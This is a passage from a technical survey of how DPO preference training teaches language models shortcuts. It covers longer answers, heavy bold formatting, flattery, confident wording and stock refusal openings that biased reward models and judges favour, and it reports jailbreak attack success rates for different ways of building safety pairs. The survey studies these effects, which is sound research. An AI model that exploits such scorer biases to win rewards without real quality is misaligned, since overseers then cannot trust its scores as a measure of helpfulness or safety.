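In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues were the first to study length growth in DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets with human labels. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. These gaps are only about 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations, yet the trained models' answers were on average twice as long as those in the data.

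On the dialogues, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers, many of which were longer than anything in the data. Part of that correlation would appear even if the policy had learned nothing about length. A trained policy gives its own answers a higher probability than the reference model does, on average, and the implicit reward adds up this advantage over all the tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer answers.

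Their remedy, which later papers call R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. After the same derivation as for ordinary DPO, the loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The plus sign looks wrong for a penalty, but it works by changing how much each pair teaches. Take $\alpha = 0.01$, the value Park and colleagues used for one set of dialogue runs. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the extra term is 1, and the pair's gradient weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The exceptions to the length cue therefore count almost three times as much as the pairs that follow it.

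In the dialogue experiment that tracked progress over two epochs, the penalised model ended with a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, and its answers were a little over half as long. At the same average length, penalised models beat ordinary DPO models by close to 20 percentage points on dialogues and 15 on summaries. The ordinary models reached that length because they were trained with a large $\beta$, which also limited everything else they could learn.

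### Whether the loss itself favours length

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO would favour length even without a biased dataset, because a longer response adds more terms to the implicit reward. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen response of 400 tokens has an implicit reward of 2 and a rejected one of 200 tokens has a reward of 1. The chosen response gets the higher reward only because it is longer, and swapping the lengths would give the rejected response the higher reward.

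DPO's derivation requires this sum, however, because it is the exact log-ratio for the whole response. The ideal policy described earlier depends only on how often each response is chosen and rejected, so summing over tokens gives it no preference for length. Any such preference must come from how a real network learns and generalises. Researchers also describe the loss inconsistently. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized" but trains with a separate length-normalised version.

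Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens. If the two responses have 400 and 200 tokens, it draws 200 at random from the longer one and leaves the rest out of the sum. To test it, they trained Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, on each of two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The table shows the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks, which was 49.7 before this training.

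| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen responses were shorter, ordinary DPO reduced the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37 to 6. SamPO prevented this collapse with the same pairs, so the loss function matters. But length predicts the label perfectly in both subsets, and a policy that had learned only to be brief would also fail many benchmarks. Leaving out the excess tokens, as SamPO does, also weakens the training toward brevity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage came from a flaw in the loss function or an ordinary shortcut in the data.

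Tülu 2 13B's AlpacaEval 2 answers were 262 tokens long before training on all of UltraFeedback, 372 after training with DPO, and 339 after training with SamPO. SamPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, 17.6% against 15.0%. On the Reddit summaries, though, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

Liu and colleagues, whose six models opened this discussion of length, developed a gentler method called LD-DPO. It keeps the excess tokens but gives them less weight. If $m$ is the length of the shorter response, the log-probability of the longer one becomes

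$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_t + \kappa \sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|} \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the text before it, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\kappa = 0$ ignores everything past the end of the shorter response.

Their theoretical argument for the method is weak. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the chosen response's probability than to the rejected one's when the chosen response is less probable, as long responses usually are. But training changes the network's weights, which affect the loss through log-probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to both log-probabilities, as the DPO gradient shows. Length matters in that gradient only because a longer response adds more terms.

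The experimental results are better. Each cell in the table gives the average length of the AlpacaEval 2 answers in tokens, then the length-controlled win rate in percent.

| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 / 6.6 | 266 / 6.7 | 198 / 7.6 | 259 / 8.8 | 208 / 10.4 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 / 23.5 | 487 / 25.5 | 461 / 26.3 | 484 / 26.1 | 449 / 28.2 |
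| Llama3-8B, base | 167 / 8.4 | 235 / 12.6 | 155 / 12.2 | 200 / 14.6 | 144 / 16.8 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 / 38.3 | 393 / 40.2 | 318 / 41.1 | 368 / 40.8 | 308 / 44.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 / 7.6 | 204 / 10.2 | 168 / 8.8 | 187 / 10.9 | 155 / 12.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 / 34.1 | 437 / 35.6 | 365 / 38.9 | 399 / 37.1 | 356 / 40.9 |

LD-DPO has the highest win rate in every row, and its answers are shorter than those of the untrained model. The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\kappa$ but list only one setting for R-DPO.

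One of their tests also complicates their explanation that length growth comes mainly from pairs with a longer chosen response. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, down-weighting the excess tokens only in rejected responses shortened answers by 42 tokens, about as much as the 41 tokens from doing so only in chosen responses.

### A retest with human labels

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, compared several of these methods on MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgments by 227 human annotators. Their method adds a term $\theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)$ to the difference in implicit reward, where $\delta$ is 1 for a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner and 0 otherwise. This term resembles Park and colleagues' penalty, but training fits $\theta$ to the labels. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

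| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 | 341 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 | 344 |

SamPO did not shorten answers on either model. R-DPO came closest to the original length, but a second measurement suggests that it overcorrected. Ferrara and colleagues measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward predicted new human labels. After DPO, accuracy was higher on pairs with a large length difference than on the others, by 13 percentage points for one model and 9 for the other, a sign that the policies relied on length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to between 0 and 5 points. R-DPO brought it to −4 points for both models, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a preference for shorter responses.

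They had already weakened R-DPO's penalty to $\alpha = 0.005$ from 0.02, which they give as the published value. At 0.02, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown than after ordinary DPO. A fixed penalty per token evidently needs tuning for each dataset.

### How much comes from the pairing rule

All of these experiments used existing datasets. To isolate the effect of pairing the best response with the worst, a researcher would keep the policy, prompts and scorer the same, change only the rule for picking pairs, and measure the length of the trained model's answers. The literature on length bias doesn't seem to include such a test.

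Xiao and colleagues varied the rule in this way, but they compared length-controlled win rates, which are designed to adjust for differences in length. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison of best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairs, but it also concerns performance rather than length. *DCRM* (2025) reports lengths for two pool sizes. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers became 4% longer after training on pairs chosen from five responses and 3% longer with eight. But *DCRM* uses its own selection rule, and five and eight are too close together to show a trend.

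We can use the correlations that Fein and colleagues measured to estimate roughly how often the rule would choose the longer response in a pair. The table gives these estimates, calculated with the formula from the worked example with quality and length. The formula assumes that scores and lengths are normally distributed.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
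| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 54% | 59% | 70% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | 53% | 56% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | 48% | 46% | 41% |

With the newer reward models and five samples, length is a much weaker cue than in the worked example, which assumed a correlation of 0.4 and gave 76%. With the AllenAI model, more extreme pairs would favour shorter responses. A weak cue may still do harm, since Park and colleagues saw answers double in length after training on data with a small average length gap.

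There is more evidence on repeated rounds, in which the policy generates new responses for each set of pairs. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that length and raw win rate rose quickly from round to round. By the third round, answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate was far below the raw one. With a length penalty, the final model's two win rates were almost the same, 50.5% and 50.3%.

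*AIPO* (2024) also reports severe length growth over rounds of self-generated pairs. It suggests that responses from the same model are so similar in quality and format that the policy has little besides length to learn from. That would also apply to best-versus-worst pairs, although the best and worst responses should differ more than two random ones. Neither study compared its pairs with random ones from the same pool, so the growth could come entirely from the scorer and the repeated rounds.

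### Filtering and balancing the pairs

Developers can also deal with length before training, as LLM-jp-4 does with its length filter. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduces a family of open models, filtered its chat model's preference pairs by length difference. Its developers tested several cutoffs and accepted some loss of performance in return for shorter answers. DPO still raised the 32-billion-parameter chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7% and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 74.4% to 86.6%. Most of Olmo 3's pairs contrast a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, so length gaps there can also reflect the models' different writing habits.

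Suppose a developer applies such a filter to the worked example's best-versus-worst pairs from five responses, dropping every pair whose lengths differ by more than one standard deviation. About 45% of the pairs remain. The average length gap falls from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.16, while the average quality gap hardly changes, from 1.40 to 1.32. The main drawback is the loss of pairs, which the developer can make up for by using more prompts. The chosen response is still longer in 62% of the remaining pairs, down from 76%, because the filter limits how much the lengths differ, not which response is longer.

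Balancing addresses the direction of the length difference. The developer keeps every pair in which the rejected response is longer and an equal number in which the chosen response is longer. In the same example, this keeps 49% of the pairs and makes the longer response equally likely to be chosen or rejected. The chosen responses are still longer by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, because the length difference tends to be larger when the chosen response is longer. Using both methods would reduce this gap further.

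*Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tested balancing on a narrower task, describing images within set limits. In the original pairs, 164 rejected responses were too short and only 60 were too long, so the data mostly favoured more text. With equal numbers of each, the share of descriptions that met all the requirements rose by 6.5 and 8.0 percentage points on two test sets. The researchers also balanced vocabulary, so not all of the gain is due to length.

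Other methods keep all the pairs and change what they teach. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) starts from 3,200 pairs, of which 1,894 have a longer chosen response and 1,083 a shorter one. It adds copies of the pairs with a length limit in the prompt, and in 1,083 of these copies the originally chosen response becomes the rejected one because it breaks the limit. This teaches the model that the right length depends on the request. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) subtracts a length term from the score before picking pairs. In the first round of self-generated data, this made the rejected responses slightly longer on average, by about a fiftieth of the original gap.

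### When the longer answer is better

All of these corrections treat extra length as mostly padding, but a longer answer may contain a step or a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Liu and colleagues' results support this. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the best value of $\kappa$ was 0.5, and ignoring the excess tokens completely gave worse answers. Similarly, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, accuracy on many benchmarks rose with length up to a peak, then levelled off or fell.

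Preference labels can't show how much length is worth. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for their model of biased annotators. If length is worth one unit more and every annotator's bias towards it is one unit smaller, the predicted votes stay the same. Someone therefore has to decide how long the language model's answers should be, or measure the value of length in some other way.

Length-controlled win rates try to do this with a statistical correction. A related approach compares answers with baseline answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) applied it to three Tülu 2 models trained with DPO. DPO had raised their win rates on ordinary AlpacaEval by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points. When lengths were matched, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or about 68% to 84% of the original improvement.

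Neither method shows whether the extra text was worth reading. If a model gives longer answers because it now includes the warning about bleach, a correction for length may remove the credit for the warning along with the credit for padding. Fein and colleagues also point out that the length-controlled win rate fits one adjustment across all prompts, although the effect of length varies from prompt to prompt. On maths problems, researchers can check whether longer answers are more often correct without using a judge. They have no such check for open-ended requests, which make up much of the preference training data.

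## Formatting and tone

Geng and colleagues, who trained models on responses from fixed pairs of a larger and a smaller model, also tested what DPO learns from a single formatting feature. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer prompts that ended with a request for bolded sections, with an exact number of sections in each answer. They then trained the same model on 16,384 of these examples and counted the bolded sections in its answers to new prompts.

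| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Supervised | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 | – | 2.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning on three-section answers moved the model towards three sections. DPO with three-section answers as the chosen responses pushed it to 81 sections, although no answer in the training data had more than three. In one sample, the trained model put almost every word in bold. Reversing the pairs, so that the two-section answers were chosen, took the average below two. Pairs with equal section counts hardly changed the average, so the effect came from the difference within each pair rather than from DPO itself.

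The pairs teach the model that more bold sections are better, but not how many are too many. A pair in which a response with 6 sections beat one with 80 would have taught it a limit. Geng and colleagues' version of DPO also means the policy can move much further before the training signal fades, because it divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. They tried $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 5$ and responses of 300 tokens, the two log-ratios must differ by 180 to produce a difference of 3 in implicit reward, six times as much as in ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

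The average of 81 sections is probably near the most that such pairs can produce. Every prompt asked for bold sections, and the researchers kept the training settings that did best on a validation set, presumably those that produced the most sections. A minority of runaway answers could also account for much of the average. Like DPO, supervised fine-tuning can produce more sections than its training examples contain. Fine-tuning on nine-section answers gave an average of 24.6.

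The chosen and rejected responses differed by only one section, so a small difference is enough to teach the model if it is in the same direction in every pair, and the two responses don't have to be the best and worst. Real best-versus-worst pairs differ in many ways at once, and in some of them the bold text will be in the rejected response. How often that happens depends on how formatting affects the score.

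### Scorers that reward formatting

Much of the early evidence on format bias comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each of several formats, they took 200 responses that used it, removed it without changing anything else, and had scorers compare the two versions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each scorer preferred the version with the format, counting ties as half.

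| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

An unbiased scorer would prefer the formatted response close to 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. ArmoRM, the reward model in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of pairing rules, almost always favored bold text, was neutral on lists, and disfavored links. Zhang and colleagues used the implicit reward of Zephyr, the DPO model trained on best-versus-random pairs, as the score, and it disfavored bold text and emojis. Format bias, like length bias, differs in direction between scorers.

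These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a scorer that always gave bold text a tiny bonus would prefer the bold version 100% of the time. Such a bonus would rarely change which of five different responses scored highest. But GPT-4's bonus is sometimes large enough to change which response it prefers. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred response B to response A until they reformatted A.

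Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. A reward model called FsfairX preferred lists 68.5% of the time. After other researchers retrained it on data meant to remove several biases, but not format bias, the figure rose to 84%.

### How few biased pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately created a format bias. They removed all responses with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, added a few pairs in which only the chosen response had the format, and trained a reward model on the result.

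| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. So few pairs can have such a large effect because they are the only ones that contain the format, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them.

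In ordinary preference data, some pairs contradict the preference for list formatting. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind the Skywork reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time, so they chose the response without it in about a third of such pairs.

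The earlier example, in which headings raised the judge's score by half a standard deviation, shows roughly how extreme pairing would change this figure. When only one response in a random pair has headings, the judge prefers it about 64% of the time, close to the share that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. With the same judge, the share would be about 76% for the best and worst of five responses and 94% for the best and worst of 200. The more extreme the pairs, the closer ordinary data come to the one-sided data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

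When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with formatting from a fuller version of the dataset, they lost 57% of the pairs, and the reward model did worse on a standard test. Their alternative is a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, trained so that their sum predicts the labels. A penalty keeps the quality output from correlating with the number of bold words or list items, and the developer scores responses with that output alone. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on most of the test.

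### Formatting after best-versus-worst training

Zhang and colleagues also tested best-versus-worst pairs directly by training policies on them. They took five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them separately with four reward models: the baseline trained on data without formatting, one biased towards bold text, one towards lists, and one towards both.

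All four policies used bold text and lists more often than the original model, which already used both a lot. The reward model biased towards bold text produced a larger increase in bold. But formatting also increased with the baseline reward model, which had almost no preference for lists in the direct test. Responses with lists may also have had something else that it rewarded, such as more detail. The researchers didn't train on random pairs from the same responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from pairing the best response with the worst.

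They did test the effect of repeated rounds, starting from a model that used less formatting. One version trained once on pairs from 60,000 prompts. Another trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts and wrote new responses for each round. After one round, the second version was about as biased toward formatting as the first was after all 60,000 prompts, and it ended up clearly more biased. As with length, sampling again after the policy has changed seems to matter more than the number of pairs. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model also produced more formatting than a single round of DPO.

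### Confidence, flattery and agreement

Tone is harder to study than bold text, because a script can't remove it from a response. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, then rewrote the results without that feature. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, so traces of rewriting couldn't be used to tell them apart. They tested flattery on questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

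People chose the flattering version about half of the time. Three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Four Skywork reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the pairs. A scorer can therefore favor flattery as often as people do and still often reward it in pairs where most people don't prefer it.

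The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, because people liked the structured version nearly as much as the reward models did. Lists may therefore be part of what readers want on these questions, and if so, a policy that learns to use them hasn't learned a shortcut.

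Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the rejected response was rewritten to show more of the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four points for flattery and five for lists. The reward models had favoured flattery and lists no more than people did, so the extra pairs made them favour these features less than people do.

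Scorers also reward confident wording. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. An accurate scorer should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

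If all five of a policy's responses to a question are wrong, a reward model biased toward confidence will tend to pick the most confident one as the chosen response. Fein and colleagues considerably reduced this bias by removing one direction from the reward model's activations, as they also did for length bias. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers for questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers for those they got wrong.

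The same correction didn't work well for agreement with the user, or for a tendency to score text by how closely it resembles a particular model's writing. On-policy pairs largely avoid the writing-style problem but don't protect against flattery, because the same model may agree with the user in one sample and disagree in the next. Neither Fein nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a policy on best-versus-worst pairs, so it is unknown how much flattery such pairs would teach.

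### Describing preference data in words

The studies so far tested features that the researchers already suspected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features without choosing them in advance. They convert both responses in a pair to embeddings, lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each difference from about 4 of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a phrase. To check the description, another model applies it to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the resulting values correlate with the autoencoder's values for that feature.

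The last step estimates how each feature affects which response people choose:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference between responses $A$ and $B$ in feature $j$, and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count, so the estimate $\beta_j$ holds length constant. This $\beta_j$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. In predicting choices, the features achieve about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

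Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how some features change a response's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
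| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Structured formatting and direct answers did well across datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people discussed values with language models. Preferences about tone often conflicted. For example, jokes helped on LMArena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, and in the Reddit data, which rank comments by upvotes, but they hurt in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on contradictory signals about tone.

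People within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, annotators strongly prefer lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. The annotators also tended to reject answers that offered eco-friendly options. Three-quarters of them describe themselves as politically centre or left, and the examples suggest that they rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability where it matters.

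Of these results, only those for PRISM's labels come from best-versus-worst pairs. PRISM's participants ranked answers from up to four models, and Movva and colleagues used only the top and bottom answers to estimate preferences. Using only the extremes probably makes the effects larger than they would be for random pairs, so PRISM's +9 isn't directly comparable with LMArena's +19. The Reddit data also leave out close calls, because the winning comment needed at least twice as many upvotes as the losing one. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and were ranked by people, so even these results are weak evidence about pairs in which a policy writes the answers and a reward model scores them.

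Other methods have a language model propose the features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference pairs into written principles. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from each method on each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 helped to predict choices, compared with 28 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which missed the preference for Markdown on LMArena and tended to produce broader principles. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that "is structured with clear, distinct sections" was among the strongest positive features in HH-RLHF.

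*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) instead uses a fixed list of features. A language model explains each choice by picking one of five options in each of five categories, including style and tone. This makes datasets easy to compare, but it misses any feature that isn't on the list and assigns a tone to every choice, even if tone played no part.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model for reasons someone might choose each option, then condense the reasons into a few named dimensions. For language model responses, 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The figure may be low partly because they drew the responses at random from the whole collection, so differences in topic also count as variation. But the result also suggests that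 responses differ in many ways that nobody would give as a reason for choosing one.

A developer could run such a method on best-versus-worst pairs and on random pairs from the same pool of responses, then compare the lists of features. The developer would then check for shortcuts among the features that predict the label much better in the best-versus-worst pairs. Style, tone and refusal to answer seem like the features to check first, because Movva and colleagues found that the usual way of producing responses, sampling at a high temperature, yields pairs that differ mainly in these features.

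## Refusals and safety training

When a request is harmful, the best response is often a refusal and the worst is often a full answer. The two responses can differ from the first word, and refusals of very different requests tend to begin the same way. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected two chat models' responses to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses to harmless instructions, but in more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

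A policy trained on such pairs could learn what makes a request harmful, or it could just learn to favour the refusal's opening. Once it has learned an opening that distinguishes the two responses in every pair, little training signal remains for anything else, as with the friendly sentence in the earlier example. Because the opening contains nothing about the request, the policy may start using it on harmless requests too.

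Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to answer every harmful prompt with the same refusal, or with the same unrelated sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful prompts outside the training set. It therefore learned the refusal much as it would have learned any fixed string.

The scorer can make the problem worse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, put an apology in front of 4,606 responses, left the rest unchanged, and had 11 language models judge which version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic version by 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no bias.

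The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, which is closer to how a developer picks the best of several samples. In these comparisons, adding the apology to one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 13 points with GPT-4o. With such a judge, the chosen response may apologise and then answer the harmful request anyway.

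### Seven ways to build safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the responses affects safety training. They fine-tuned each of six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven sets of pairs, each in a different way, for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained each model on each set with DPO.

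To measure the attack success rate, the researchers gave every trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the rates in percent.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Policy's own | 64 | 57 |
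| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 56 | 54 |
| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 50 | 55 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same pool | 26 | 28 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 30 | 22 |
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | The dataset's other response | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the policy's own | Worst of the policy's own | 16 | 14 |

Pairing the best and worst of the policy's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The 11-point advantage over human-labeled pairs for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be due to chance, but the difference is in the same direction for all six models. The 40-point advantage over pairs with GPT-4o's responses is far too large to be due to chance.

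Pairing the best response with the worst did not cause the high rates, since the safest set and both mixed pools were built this way. All three did better than the three sets that always paired another source's response with the policy's own. But the experiment doesn't show that best-versus-worst pairing helped, because it had no random pairs of the policy's own responses for comparison.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. The human-labeled pairs complicate this conclusion, because they did about as well as the mixed pools even though neither response comes from the policy. Two of the seven sets share the same chosen responses, which human annotators preferred, but differ in their rejected responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the policy's own raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%. In the three sets with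 the highest rates, the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, so a policy can learn to tell the sources apart instead of learning what is safe.

Wrong labels may also have contributed. In those three sets, no reward model checked whether the policy's own response was the worse one, and after safety fine-tuning it may sometimes have been the safer of the two. But a reward model did rank the responses from the pool of six similar models, and that pool still gave a higher rate than the policy's own responses in every case. The full results don't include the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the mismatched pairs made them less safe or only failed to help.

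When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general UltraFeedback prompts, the average accuracy on five benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points for any model. They think this suggests that the problem is specific to safety. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so they may not measure what the policy has learned about style.

### Loss curves and separability

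Training loss was a misleading guide to safety. When DPO used pairs of GPT-4o's responses and the policy's own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, whereas it fell slowly and remained fairly high on the best and worst of the policy's own responses. Yet the models trained on the GPT-4o pairs were much less safe. Similarly, in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the pairs with the lowest training loss led to disappointing win rates.

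To measure how much the chosen and rejected responses in a dataset differed, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to output 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. The outputs clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap for the GPT-4o pairs, but overlapped considerably for the policy's own responses.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all six models and the different sets of pairs. The safest models came from data with moderate separability. They suggest that a policy trained on highly separable pairs learns superficial patterns, while the safety signal in pairs that are very hard to separate is too weak or inconsistent.

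High separability can come from the difference that the developer wants to teach, so it isn't a fault in itself. If every chosen response refuses a harmful request and every rejected one answers it in full, a classifier should separate them easily. But its loss could be just as low if GPT-4o's punctuation revealed the label, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. The plot also compares datasets that differ in their sources and labels, so it doesn't show that moving a given dataset towards moderate separability would make a model safer.

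### The cue that nobody found

Wang and colleagues removed one difference at a time to try to identify what the policies had learned. They started with pairs that each contained a human-preferred response and one of the policy's own, where the attack success rate was 51%.

- The policy's own responses to the safety prompts were much longer than the human-preferred ones. Matching the average lengths of the two sides gave a rate of 49%.
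- Some of the policy's own responses contained stray speaker labels, list symbols and other artefacts. Removing these gave 60%.
- GPT-4 rated how relevant each response was to its prompt, and the two sides differed. Keeping only pairs with equal relevance ratings gave 53%.

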